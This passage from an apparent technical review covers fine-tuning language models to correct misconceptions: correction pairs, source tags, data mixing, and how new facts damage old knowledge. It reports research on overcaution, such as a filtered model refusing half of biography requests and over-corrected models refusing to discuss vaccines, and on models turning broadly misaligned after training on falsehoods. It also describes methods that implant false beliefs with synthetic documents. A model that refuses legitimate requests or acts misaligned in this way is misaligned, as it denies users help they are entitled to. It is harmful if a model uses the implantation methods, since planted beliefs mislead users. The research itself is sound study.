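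This finding seems to contradict the immunization study, where models trained on labelled falsehoods became better at rejecting them. Both findings can hold because the loss rewards different outputs in each case. A synthetic document runs to about 500 tokens, and a one-sentence disclaimer adds perhaps 20. The model is also trained to produce the rest of the document, which asserts the claim, and across 40,000 documents that comes to about 20 million tokens. In a correction pair, the claim goes in the prompt and the rebuttal is the target, so the model is trained to contradict the claim. Immunization therefore probably works more because of the corrected answers than because of the labels.

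The experiments also differ in the amount of training data and the range of tests. Raza and colleagues used roughly one correction per claim, while Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents. Slocum and colleagues also ran a much wider set of tests of belief than Raza and colleagues, who tested whether a model rejects a claim it is shown.

Another result from *Believe It or Not* supports this account. Slocum and colleagues found that training on both sides of synthetic chats implanted the false belief about as well as training on documents did, but masking the user's messages weakened the belief. A developer who forgets to mask the prompts in a set of correction pairs would therefore train the model to write both the myths and the corrections.

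Context can sometimes limit the harm from training on false facts. In another test, a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a chat) told the model that certain facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. After training, the researchers removed the instruction, and the model no longer asserted the false facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was only partly effective with documents, so relying on it would be risky.

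Disclaimers were least effective for plausible claims, and a learned misconception is almost by definition plausible to the model. This is a good reason not to train on whole fact-checking articles, which often repeat the claim in the headline and quote it at length before rebutting it. The developer should extract the correction, or at least mask the quotations.

### Marking which sources to trust

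A label may work better if the model has first learned what the label implies. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and a dataset about famous people.

They replaced each person's name with a meaningless alias and wrote short definitions linking aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as tags for reliable and unreliable definitions. In the first stage of training, the model saw these definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. If a definition with the unreliable tag linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates, such as that abc lived in the UK.

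In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. It then answered questions better about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage showed that the tags still indicated reliability. The model had learned to take in more from definitions with the reliable tag than from those with the other tag.

The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it depended on how well the tag had predicted the truth. When the tag was right only half the time, it had no effect. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a particular definition agreed with the questions. Larger models showed a stronger effect, and larger training batches weakened it. On direct questions about who an alias was, the model did better with a brand-new tag than with the reliable one. This fits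 poorly with the other results, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why it happened.

Slocum and colleagues found no similar effect. Rewriting their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claim. This is probably because their model had never trained on examples where an institution's name predicted which answers were right. Ordinary pretraining rarely provides such examples. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining text comes without information about its source, so a model has to judge sources mainly by style. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address in front of its text, then leaves the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them.

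The model also has to be able to use the label when it makes later predictions. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) compared two ways of handling corrupted words in training text. Masking the loss on those words did not solve the problem, because the model still read them when predicting later ones. Keeping the loss and adding a mark that the model could read during later predictions helped.

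A developer who wants source tags to work could therefore follow the two-stage design. The first stage would pair tagged statements with questions whose answers agree with the fact-checkers and disagree with the myth sites. The second would add the corrections, with the fact-checkers' tag. The researchers didn't try this on popular misconceptions, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues stress that they used only toy datasets. Correction pairs don't need tags, since the target already contradicts the myth.

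### Wording the correction

A training target that only labels a claim false doesn't teach the model what to answer when a user asks about the topic without mentioning the claim. The correction should state the accurate answer, preferably first, and in enough detail to make sense without the myth.

A correction should probably give reasons as well. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to assert things it disbelieves can damage its behaviour on unrelated questions. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to maths problems, graded by how wrong they were. After training on mildly wrong answers, the model gave *misaligned* replies, meaning roughly harmful or ill-intentioned ones, to unrelated test questions 4% of the time. After training on the most wrong answers, it did so over 60% of the time.

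They then changed the outcomes of 12 recent news events, one at a time, and wrote each false version in two ways. For the first dataset, they instructed the model that wrote the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the outcome had happened, along with its consequences. The second dataset caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 events. Misalignment was greatest when the trained model asserted the false outcome but, judging by a probe of its activations, still represented the real one as true.

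A true correction can also contradict what a model has learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that the model can't distinguish such an update from a false fact, but they didn't test this, since their true examples were about events the model already answered correctly. The risk may be small for popular myths, because the model may already represent the truth and easily learn to state it. Still, explaining the correction is an easy precaution. For the goldfish, a target could describe how researchers train the fish to respond to a signal and test them again much later. That gives the model more to connect with its other knowledge than "several months" alone.

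The variety of the training examples matters more than their polish. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied how many different prompts had generated them. More variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related reasoning. Stating the claim clearly and consistently also helped more than making the documents realistic. The implanted claims were false, but true ones probably behave the same way. Ten pairs that bring up goldfish memory in homework, aquarium advice and a pub quiz should therefore help more than ten paraphrases of one question.

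### How much ordinary data to mix in

Raza and colleagues varied the share of corrections for Mistral-7B. They call this share the dose.

| Dose | TruthfulQA | Rejection of false claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (untouched model) | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

Most of the benefit is already present at 5%. Going from 10% to 20% raises the rejection rate by 1.5 points, or three claims out of 200, and lowers the MMLU score by 1.9 points. At 20%, the MMLU score is 3.2 points below the untouched model's. Raza and colleagues recommend 5–10%, which is reasonable for this model and this mix.

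The table also gives some evidence that the corrections themselves work, since the gains rise with the dose and SQuAD alone would not obviously cause that. But the amount of SQuAD data may have changed too. If the 1,611 claims stayed fixed, a 20% dose would mean only 6,444 SQuAD pairs, compared with nearly 79,000 at 2%. Part of the MMLU loss could then come from having less ordinary data.

A bigger problem is that the ordinary data, SQuAD pairs, consists of questions with straightforward answers rather than bare claims. If every bare claim in the training set is false, the model can lower its loss by learning to reject anything that looks like a claim. This is *over-correction*, the rejection of true claims because they resemble myths. Raza and colleagues list a version of this risk, in which a model trained on health myths refuses to discuss vaccines at all.

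In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared methods for catching false assumptions in questions, most of them based on prompts. Methods that were better at identifying false assumptions tended to be worse at recognizing true ones. For example, when Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer without outside evidence, it correctly rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones.

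They also labelled 100 real questions to chatbots by hand and found false assumptions in about 13%. At that rate, a small loss on ordinary questions can cancel a large gain on myths. If a model improved by 30 points on questions with false assumptions, about as much as immunization improved rejection, its overall score would rise by 0.13 × 30, or 3.9 points. A fall of about 4.5 points on the other 87% of questions would cancel that gain.

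The training set therefore needs true claims in the same form as the false ones, including true claims that sound like myths. A convenient method, used in *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025), is to take explanations from fact-checking articles, keep one version unchanged, and introduce errors into the numbers, names or topics of another. Each true example then has a false counterpart that differs in a detail, so the model can't tell them apart by style.

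Mixing in ordinary data also helps keep the model from bringing up the subject of the corrections where it doesn't belong. Models that Slocum and colleagues trained only on synthetic documents sometimes mentioned the implanted fact when answering distantly related questions. One model named a particular ALS drug when asked about careers in health policy. Adding an equal amount of web text made this less common. Putting a short marker in front of each synthetic document, and masking the loss on the marker, reduced it further because the model learned to connect the subject with the marker. This had little effect on the model's belief in the fact.

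*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that masking the loss on a marker helped, though it is unclear why. That work used a 120-billion-parameter model for a different purpose, but a model trained on thousands of goldfish corrections would probably benefit from the same masking.

### Training the model to repair the question first

In ordinary SFT, the model has to learn to notice the false assumption, correct it and answer the question, all from the same example. *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits this into three training stages, each starting from the previous stage's model.

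They first asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert small errors into questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. For each question they generated three altered versions and kept one that stayed close to the original wording and made a model answer wrongly more than half the time. One altered question called the fibre Kevlar a "low strength" material, and the model then gave the wrong year for its invention in two of three attempts. Selecting questions that mislead a model is a good idea and would also work for myths. The labels aren't perfect, since one published example of a "misleading" question only adds that a stadium in Atlanta is in the United States.

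The stages work as follows.

1. The model sees 4,000 original and 4,000 altered questions and learns to answer "YES" or "NO" to whether each contains an error. The loss is the cross-entropy on that label.
2. It learns to rewrite each altered question as the original. The loss compares the two questions' meanings through the cosine similarity of their vector representations, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would push the two questions apart, presumably a slip.)
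3. It learns to answer the original or repaired question, with the usual SFT loss.

The comparison model received ordinary SFT on the same questions. The table shows accuracy on two sets of altered questions. In the first, the model must detect a hallucination, and in the second it must answer commonsense questions padded with distracting details.

| Model | Detection: original / SFT / three stages | Commonsense: original / SFT / three stages |
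|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 46.2 / 48.1 / 52.5 | 62.1 / 63.7 / 67.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 51.1 / 58.6 / 68.0 | 68.8 / 69.9 / 74.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 49.6 / 53.2 / 66.9 | 64.9 / 64.3 / 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 / 60.7 / 71.3 | 71.6 / 73.3 / 78.6 |

The staged models did better on every test, including the commonsense questions, which weren't in the training data. Most of the gain came from the first stage, learning to spot errors, which raised Llama3-8B's detection rate from 49.6% to 62.1%. Learning to rewrite the question added less than a point, and learning to answer added about four. The detection test requires a yes-or-no verdict, as the first stage does, so that stage partly trains the model for the test. A developer with limited time could reasonably add the error-spotting examples to an ordinary set of correction pairs and skip the rewriting.

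The method works better on questions with false assumptions than on open questions that invite a myth as an answer. HaluEval questions come with a background passage, so the model can often find the error by comparing the question with the passage, even if it hasn't learned the fact. An open question such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" contains no error to correct. When Li and colleagues ran a first-stage model on TruthfulQA, it flagged only 6.3% of the questions.

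## When a correction teaches a fact the model did not have

The true answer never appeared among the model's samples for the goldfish question, so fine-tuning has to teach it a new fact, that goldfish remember things for months. This is possible, but a model that learns new facts this way often starts giving wrong answers to other questions it used to get right. The damage depends heavily on how long training lasts and what else is in the data.

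### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or who someone married. They sorted the questions with SliCK and built sets that differed only in the share of Unknown questions (those about facts new to the model), which ranged from none to all. They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly.

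After each epoch, they also tested the model on a separate set of questions. *Early stopping* means keeping the version that scores best on that set, which here came after 5 to 10 epochs.

The final test shared no subjects or answers with the training data, so the model couldn't learn test answers during fine-tuning. When one version scored lower than another, it was mostly because it could no longer answer questions that PaLM 2-S could answer before fine-tuning.

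The model learned Unknown facts more slowly than Known ones, and at the early-stopping point it had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, the Unknown examples lowered accuracy a lot, and the drop grew with their share of the data. Models trained on only the Known examples lost very little accuracy when training continued past the early-stopping point.

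Early stopping therefore limits the damage mainly by ending training before the model has learned the new facts. That suits a developer whose data contains new facts by accident, but a developer who wants to correct the goldfish myth could end up with a model that still repeats it.

### A half-unknown training set

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear equation to the results from all epochs of these runs. Let $|D|$ be the number of training examples, and let $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ be the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Its test accuracy, in per cent, is then roughly

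$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

For a set with 3,071 Known and 3,071 Unknown examples, the equation predicts that a model that has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones will score 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%. Once the model has learned the Unknown examples too, its predicted score drops by 8.3 × 0.5 points to 36.4%, which more than cancels the gain from the Known examples. In the actual run, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted drop is almost exactly right.

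The damage also extended to seven kinds of fact absent from the training data, though the effect was less than half as large (+3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones). For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could make the model worse at identifying who founded a company.

If corrections make up 5% of the data, as in the immunization study, and all of them are Unknown, the equation predicts a loss of only 0.4 points. This prediction may not hold for corrections, because Gekhman and colleagues spread the Unknown examples evenly across the 12 kinds of fact, while corrections all deal with the same kind of question.

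New facts concentrated in one type of question can do more harm than their overall share of the training data suggests. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 2,000 of them in extra pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about the four attributes. When every training question about one attribute concerned people the model had not been taught, its accuracy on that attribute for people it had been taught fell by more than half. Its accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

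They then replaced only some of the training questions about one attribute with questions about unfamiliar people. Accuracy declined slowly until most of the questions were about unfamiliar people, but when they removed the questions about familiar people, even a few about unfamiliar people lowered accuracy substantially.

If myth questions behave like one of these attributes, the worst training set is one made up entirely of myths the model gets wrong. An easy precaution is to include some myth questions the model already answers correctly, such as whether you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon.

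### Corrections the model can sometimes produce

The knuckle correction isn't new to the model in the same way, because the question is WeaklyKnown, meaning the model sometimes gives the true answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a separate model on each category of facts and tested each model on other facts from every category. The table gives accuracy at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts | WeaklyKnown test facts | All test facts |
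|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 40.5 → 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 43.6 → 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 39.2 → 35.4 |
| Unknown | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 37.5 → 25.8 |

Long training on WeaklyKnown facts doubled accuracy on other WeaklyKnown facts, from 8.6% to 17.2%, but cut accuracy on HighlyKnown facts from 95.0% to 73.5%. The test set had 1,856 WeaklyKnown questions and 2,464 HighlyKnown ones, so the model gained about 160 correct answers that it had struggled to produce and lost about 530 that it had known well.

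By the end of training, the model had learned all the WeaklyKnown facts it was trained on. Training on the knuckle correction for long enough would very likely teach it too, but could make other answers worse. That risk remains even though the model sometimes produces the truth already.

MaybeKnown facts, which the model's greedy answers get right with some prompts, made the best training data. Training on them gave about ten points higher accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts than training on HighlyKnown facts did, and continued training did little harm. Corrections that teach MaybeKnown facts are therefore the safest to include.

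Surrounding the corrections only with facts the model knows perfectly can make it worse at recalling facts it knows weakly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on HighlyKnown facts alone. Its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts outside the training data fell from about 15–17% to 4–5%. When they added Unknown facts to the training data, accuracy stayed near 14%. They suggest that practice on easily recalled facts makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve. The model could then give the true answer to the knuckle question less often than it did before training. The ordinary data should therefore include some MaybeKnown facts.

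### Learned guessing, limited capacity or interference

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why learning one fact might damage a model's knowledge of another. Under *learned guessing*, SFT rewards the model for answering when it lacks the fact, so it learns to guess. Under *limited capacity*, the weights can hold only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones. Under *interference*, the model stores similar facts in overlapping ways, so changing one also alters similar ones.

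Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give the most precise version of learned guessing. When the model can't connect a training question to anything it has learned, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best guess that ignores the question is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

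Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target, and $\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$ is the loss on $s_i$ from giving the same answer distribution $P$ to every question. For SFT, the best $P$ matches how often each answer appears in the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They fine-tuned one model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly from A to D, and another on a set where the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as the answer. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C. Both models gave more weight to the correct letter on familiar questions.

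So if 80% of the unfamiliar claims in a training set have the target "No, that's a myth", the model should tend to over-correct, giving that verdict to about 80% of the unfamiliar claims it sees later, whether or not they are true. The prediction is less clear for a firmly held myth. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model answered, which would count the goldfish myth as unfamiliar. But a model that says "a few seconds" 95% of the time already has an answer, so it may not guess blindly. Kang and colleagues leave such partly familiar questions open.

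Kaplan and colleagues set up an experiment in which the three explanations predict different results. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries various made-up places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, the countries and the number of facts were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the facts. The researchers then tested it on real places it had known before this training.

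Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than about 4 points with a million random identifiers. Replacing the country names with made-up names or codes hardly changed either result, so the drop depended on the places being asked about, not on the answers.

They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representation of each name and those of real cities. The table shows these similarities and the damage from teaching the model 10,000 places of each type.

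| Type of place name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces swapped | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece swapped | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Limited capacity is a poor explanation for these results. A million facts of one type did almost no damage, so 10,000 facts of another type can hardly have used up the model's capacity. Learned guessing also explains them poorly, since both types gave the model the same practice at answering questions about unfamiliar places. However, random identifiers may be easy to recognise, so the model might learn to guess only when it sees one. The results for the intermediate names don't fully rule this out, because those names also look less and less like the names of real places.

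Learned guessing is probably a different error from forgetting. Kang and colleagues show what a model outputs when it never learned the answer, while Kaplan and colleagues measure the loss of answers it had learned. The same training set could cause both errors.

Kaplan and colleagues back up the interference explanation with a simple model of factual memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a vector $k$, called its key, and each answer, such as Italy, has a vector $u$. A training step that teaches answer $a$ for a new subject $j$ also changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

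$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a-\bar u\rangle\ \langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which for vectors of equal length is larger the more closely they point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because both keys look like cities. The model gets Milan wrong once Greece overtakes Italy, and that takes less when the model was unsure to begin with. This fits another of their results, in which ordinary fine-tuning with Unknown facts cost MaybeKnown facts about 21 points and HighlyKnown facts about 13.

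The account predicts which names do more damage but not how much. In this model, interference grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old fact. If the scores in the table measure this similarity, a million random identifiers should do much more damage than 10,000 name-like places, but they did less, about 4 points compared with 10. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and the scores may be a poor measure of the relevant similarity.

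The meaning of "similar" is also unsettled. Dang and colleagues rewrote their tasks to separate wording from meaning. After training on new facts in one task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. They link the damage to *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier words as it produces the next one. Training on unfamiliar people made the model attend less to the person's name in the question and more to the words around it. This is another reason to vary the wording of corrections, because training on a hundred myths in one template could damage the model's answers to everything else users ask in that form.

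Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* that similar names explain very little of the damage. They changed facts in four recent open models and checked about 139,000 pairs, each containing a changed fact and another that the model had previously answered correctly. When the names in a pair were nearly identical, the model got the other fact wrong 64% of the time, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total. When the names were quite different, the rate was still about 35%. This is evidence against simple confusion between names as the explanation. It is less of a problem for interference as an explanation, because the model may still represent Milan and Pasadena as cities even though their names share few letters.

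Interference is the best supported of the three explanations for lost facts. It also means that the number of corrections poorly predicts the damage they will do.

### Teaching facts with less damage

Kaplan and colleagues compared several remedies by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. They measured how many Unknown facts the model learned and how well it answered HighlyKnown questions that were not in the training data. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on these held-out questions rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts.

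| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

A language model alternates between *attention layers*, which move information between words, and *feed-forward layers*, which process each word's representation separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. When only the attention layers were updated and the rest were frozen, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. This method, called *parameter freezing*, protects old facts by blocking new ones, as early stopping does. It could help a developer who wants the model to voice corrections it already knows, for example by interrupting a task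 built on a false claim, but it wouldn't teach the model the goldfish fact. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, updating all the attention weights did not prevent the damage, and the researchers had to train only a single set of them.

Training small added matrices with LoRA, as the immunization study did, recovered about five of the 15 points. Other methods that limit how much the weights change did no better.

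*Self-distillation* instead limits how far the model's answers can move. The developer first trains the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and keeps a frozen copy as the teacher. Training then continues on the full data with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{(\tau)}\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{(\tau)}\big]$$

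The KL divergence compares the current model's next-token probabilities with the teacher's, averaged over the tokens in the training examples. The number $\lambda$ sets the term's strength, and $\tau$ is a temperature applied to both models. Kaplan and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.5$. The term resembles the KL penalty in preference training.

With self-distillation, the model lost only about 2 points and learned almost as many new facts. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed much the same benefit. It also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, where the facts are scattered through longer answers. There the model finished 1.7 points below the best accuracy on known facts that any of the runs reached, compared with 7.4 points for ordinary SFT. (That test used only 229 questions, so each one counts for 0.4 points.)

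A simpler remedy, which Dang and colleagues call KnownPatch, is to finish training on facts that the model already knew. They trained first on facts about unfamiliar people, then on facts about familiar ones, who made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. At 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar people, and on real-world questions it was slightly higher. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well.

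*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly hurt its answers about people it had learned about in pretraining, while it picked up the new facts more slowly. Mixing existing knowledge into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented this damage. If the same happens with corrections, early stopping may not find a safe point. Developers should test the model on old facts throughout training and not assume that the first few epochs are harmless.

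### Dropping new facts or saying "I don't know"

The developer could also avoid teaching new facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, Recall Rewrite, in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each training answer into separate claims. For each claim that depended on knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. They kept the claim if the base model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. The model that wrote the questions then rewrote the training answer without the claims that failed, or turned it into a refusal if too little was left.

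Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 examples treated this way and asked it for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% after ordinary SFT. But the model refused 252 of the requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The researchers describe the result as more cautious answering rather than better knowledge.

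In a more controlled test, they kept the number of answers and refusals fixed and varied the share of known claims among the factual claims in the answers. With only known claims, 52% of the biography claims were supported. With half known and half unknown, it was 40%, and with only unknown claims it was 39%. Almost all the harm had appeared by the halfway point, which doesn't fit the straight line that Gekhman and colleagues found. (The training answers also differed in length, which may account for some of the difference.)

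Filtering had almost no effect on misconceptions. Recall Rewrite raised the model's TruthfulQA score from 54.4 to 55.5. A small gain is expected, because the filter tests whether the model can recall a claim, not whether the claim is true. A training answer that repeated the goldfish myth would pass because the model recalls that myth reliably, while an answer that corrected it would fail.

Replacing the target answer with "I don't know" keeps the question but removes the new fact. Gekhman and colleagues did this for the Unknown examples, which made up half of the training set. At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Accuracy on answered questions was the same after 50 epochs, so the usual decline with longer training had disappeared. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, and correct answers fell from 43% to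 about 36%.

The effect of training a model to say "I don't know" depends on which questions are given that answer. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues relabelled either unfamiliar trivia questions or the same number of random ones with "I don't know". The model trained on the first set learned to say it more often as questions became less familiar, while the model trained on the second said it about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

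They found the same dependence with reinforcement learning. A reward of 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining led the model to decline unfamiliar questions. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right. When they changed the reward for declining to −3, the model guessed.

This makes "I don't know" a poor training target for a firm misconception. The model repeats the goldfish myth as consistently as it gives many true answers, so its uncertainty doesn't distinguish the questions it should decline. Training on many such examples may work more like training on the random labels and make the model decline questions it could answer.

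### Replacing a belief

Most of these experiments add facts where the model had no settled answer. Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts partly because they wanted to study new knowledge, and teaching the model that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, would overwrite something it probably knew. Correcting a myth is more like the Obama example, except that the answer being overwritten is false.

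Zhang and colleagues studied replacement directly, using Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. For each fact, they wrote 150 questions and answers that taught a plausible wrong answer, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and mixed them with 500 unrelated ones. Before and after training with LoRA, they asked the models about facts linked to the changed one, directly or through up to five steps. In the pairs described earlier, the models gave wrong answers after training for about 36% of the facts they had previously answered correctly.

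After learning something else, the model was more likely to get a fact wrong if its answer was popular, meaning that many other facts shared it. Changing one of these facts also generally made the model get more of the others wrong, although this was clear and consistent only for Qwen3.5-9B. Misconceptions often concern familiar subjects, so correcting them could carry more risk than teaching obscure facts. However, the experiment replaced true answers with false ones, and a true answer may fit better with the rest of what a model has learned. To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to keep its original behaviour on a small set of popular facts, which worked better than choosing facts without regard to popularity. For a developer, this means testing and rehearsing well-known facts as well as those closest to the misconception.

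Self-distillation has a particular drawback here. Its teacher is a copy of the model from before the correction, so it still gives the myth, and the extra loss term applies to the correction examples too. Suppose the goldfish answer comes down to one token, with the truth and the myth as the only options, and the teacher puts almost all of its probability on the myth. Let $q$ be the probability that the trained model gives to the truth. With the settings Kaplan and colleagues used, the total loss is lowest where

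$$1-q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}$$

which gives $q\approx0.63$. The left side is the pull of the correction towards the truth, and the right side is the pull of the teacher towards the myth. Greedy decoding would now produce the truth, but 37% of answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would still be the myth. For a fact on which the teacher's guesses are scattered, no single wrong answer would keep nearly as much.

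A developer could apply the extra term only to the ordinary examples and use plain SFT on the corrections. That would remove the pull towards the myth, but it might also weaken the protection, because the term covered the new facts in the experiments where it worked so well. A compromise would be to use a lower $\lambda$ on the corrections.

A half-learned correction may also make a model misaligned. In the news-event experiments of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, misalignment was greater when more of the original belief survived training, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions. Normal data screening would not have revealed the problem, since a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset. True corrections may not carry the same risk, but methods that protect old knowledge could leave the myth intact even when the model gives the new answer.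 A simple check is to offer the trained model the truth and the myth as multiple-choice options and see which it favours.

### What to do with each correction

The choice depends on what the model said when the developer sampled it, and on how much the misconception matters.

| What the model says before training | Choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, with most or all prompts | Keep some | Little of the myth is left to correct |
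| Usually the myth, sometimes the truth | Keep, and stop early | The myth may survive |
| Always the myth, on a question that matters | Train with self-distillation | Extra computing, and a pull back towards the myth |
| Always the myth, on a question that matters little | Drop | The myth stays |
| Scattered wrong answers | Reword as "I don't know" | More refusals of questions the model could answer |

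For the knuckle correction, the developer should save the model after each epoch and choose the earliest version that usually gives the true answer without a clear loss on known facts. If no version does both, preference training on the model's own correct answers is a better thing to try than longer SFT.

Self-distillation is worth the extra work for a false belief about medicine or safety that the model never gets right. It needs a second copy of the model running throughout training, and the developer has to check that the myth's probability has fallen. Adding known facts at the end takes much less work and could be combined with self-distillation.

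Dropping a correction can be reasonable. Becker and colleagues suggest supplying new facts through further pretraining or by retrieving documents when the user asks, and either method could still correct the myth later. Teaching the model to answer "I don't know" suits a question like Adam Kalai's birthday, where the model could only guess. For a firmly learned myth, "I don't know" at best replaces a wrong answer with no answer, so a developer who already has the true answer should usually teach it or leave the question out. Many developers would sensibly leave out the goldfish myth because it does very little harm.

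## Whether corrections carry over to misconceptions outside the training set

A developer can write corrections for a few thousand misconceptions at most, and users will bring up many others. Much of the value of fine-tuning therefore depends on *transfer*, an improvement on questions outside the training data. There are four kinds of transfer, and the examples below are for a model trained on the knuckle correction.

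| Transfer to | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewordings | "Will popping my fingers ruin my joints?" |
| Other claims in the same domain | Another health myth, such as that reading in dim light damages your eyes |
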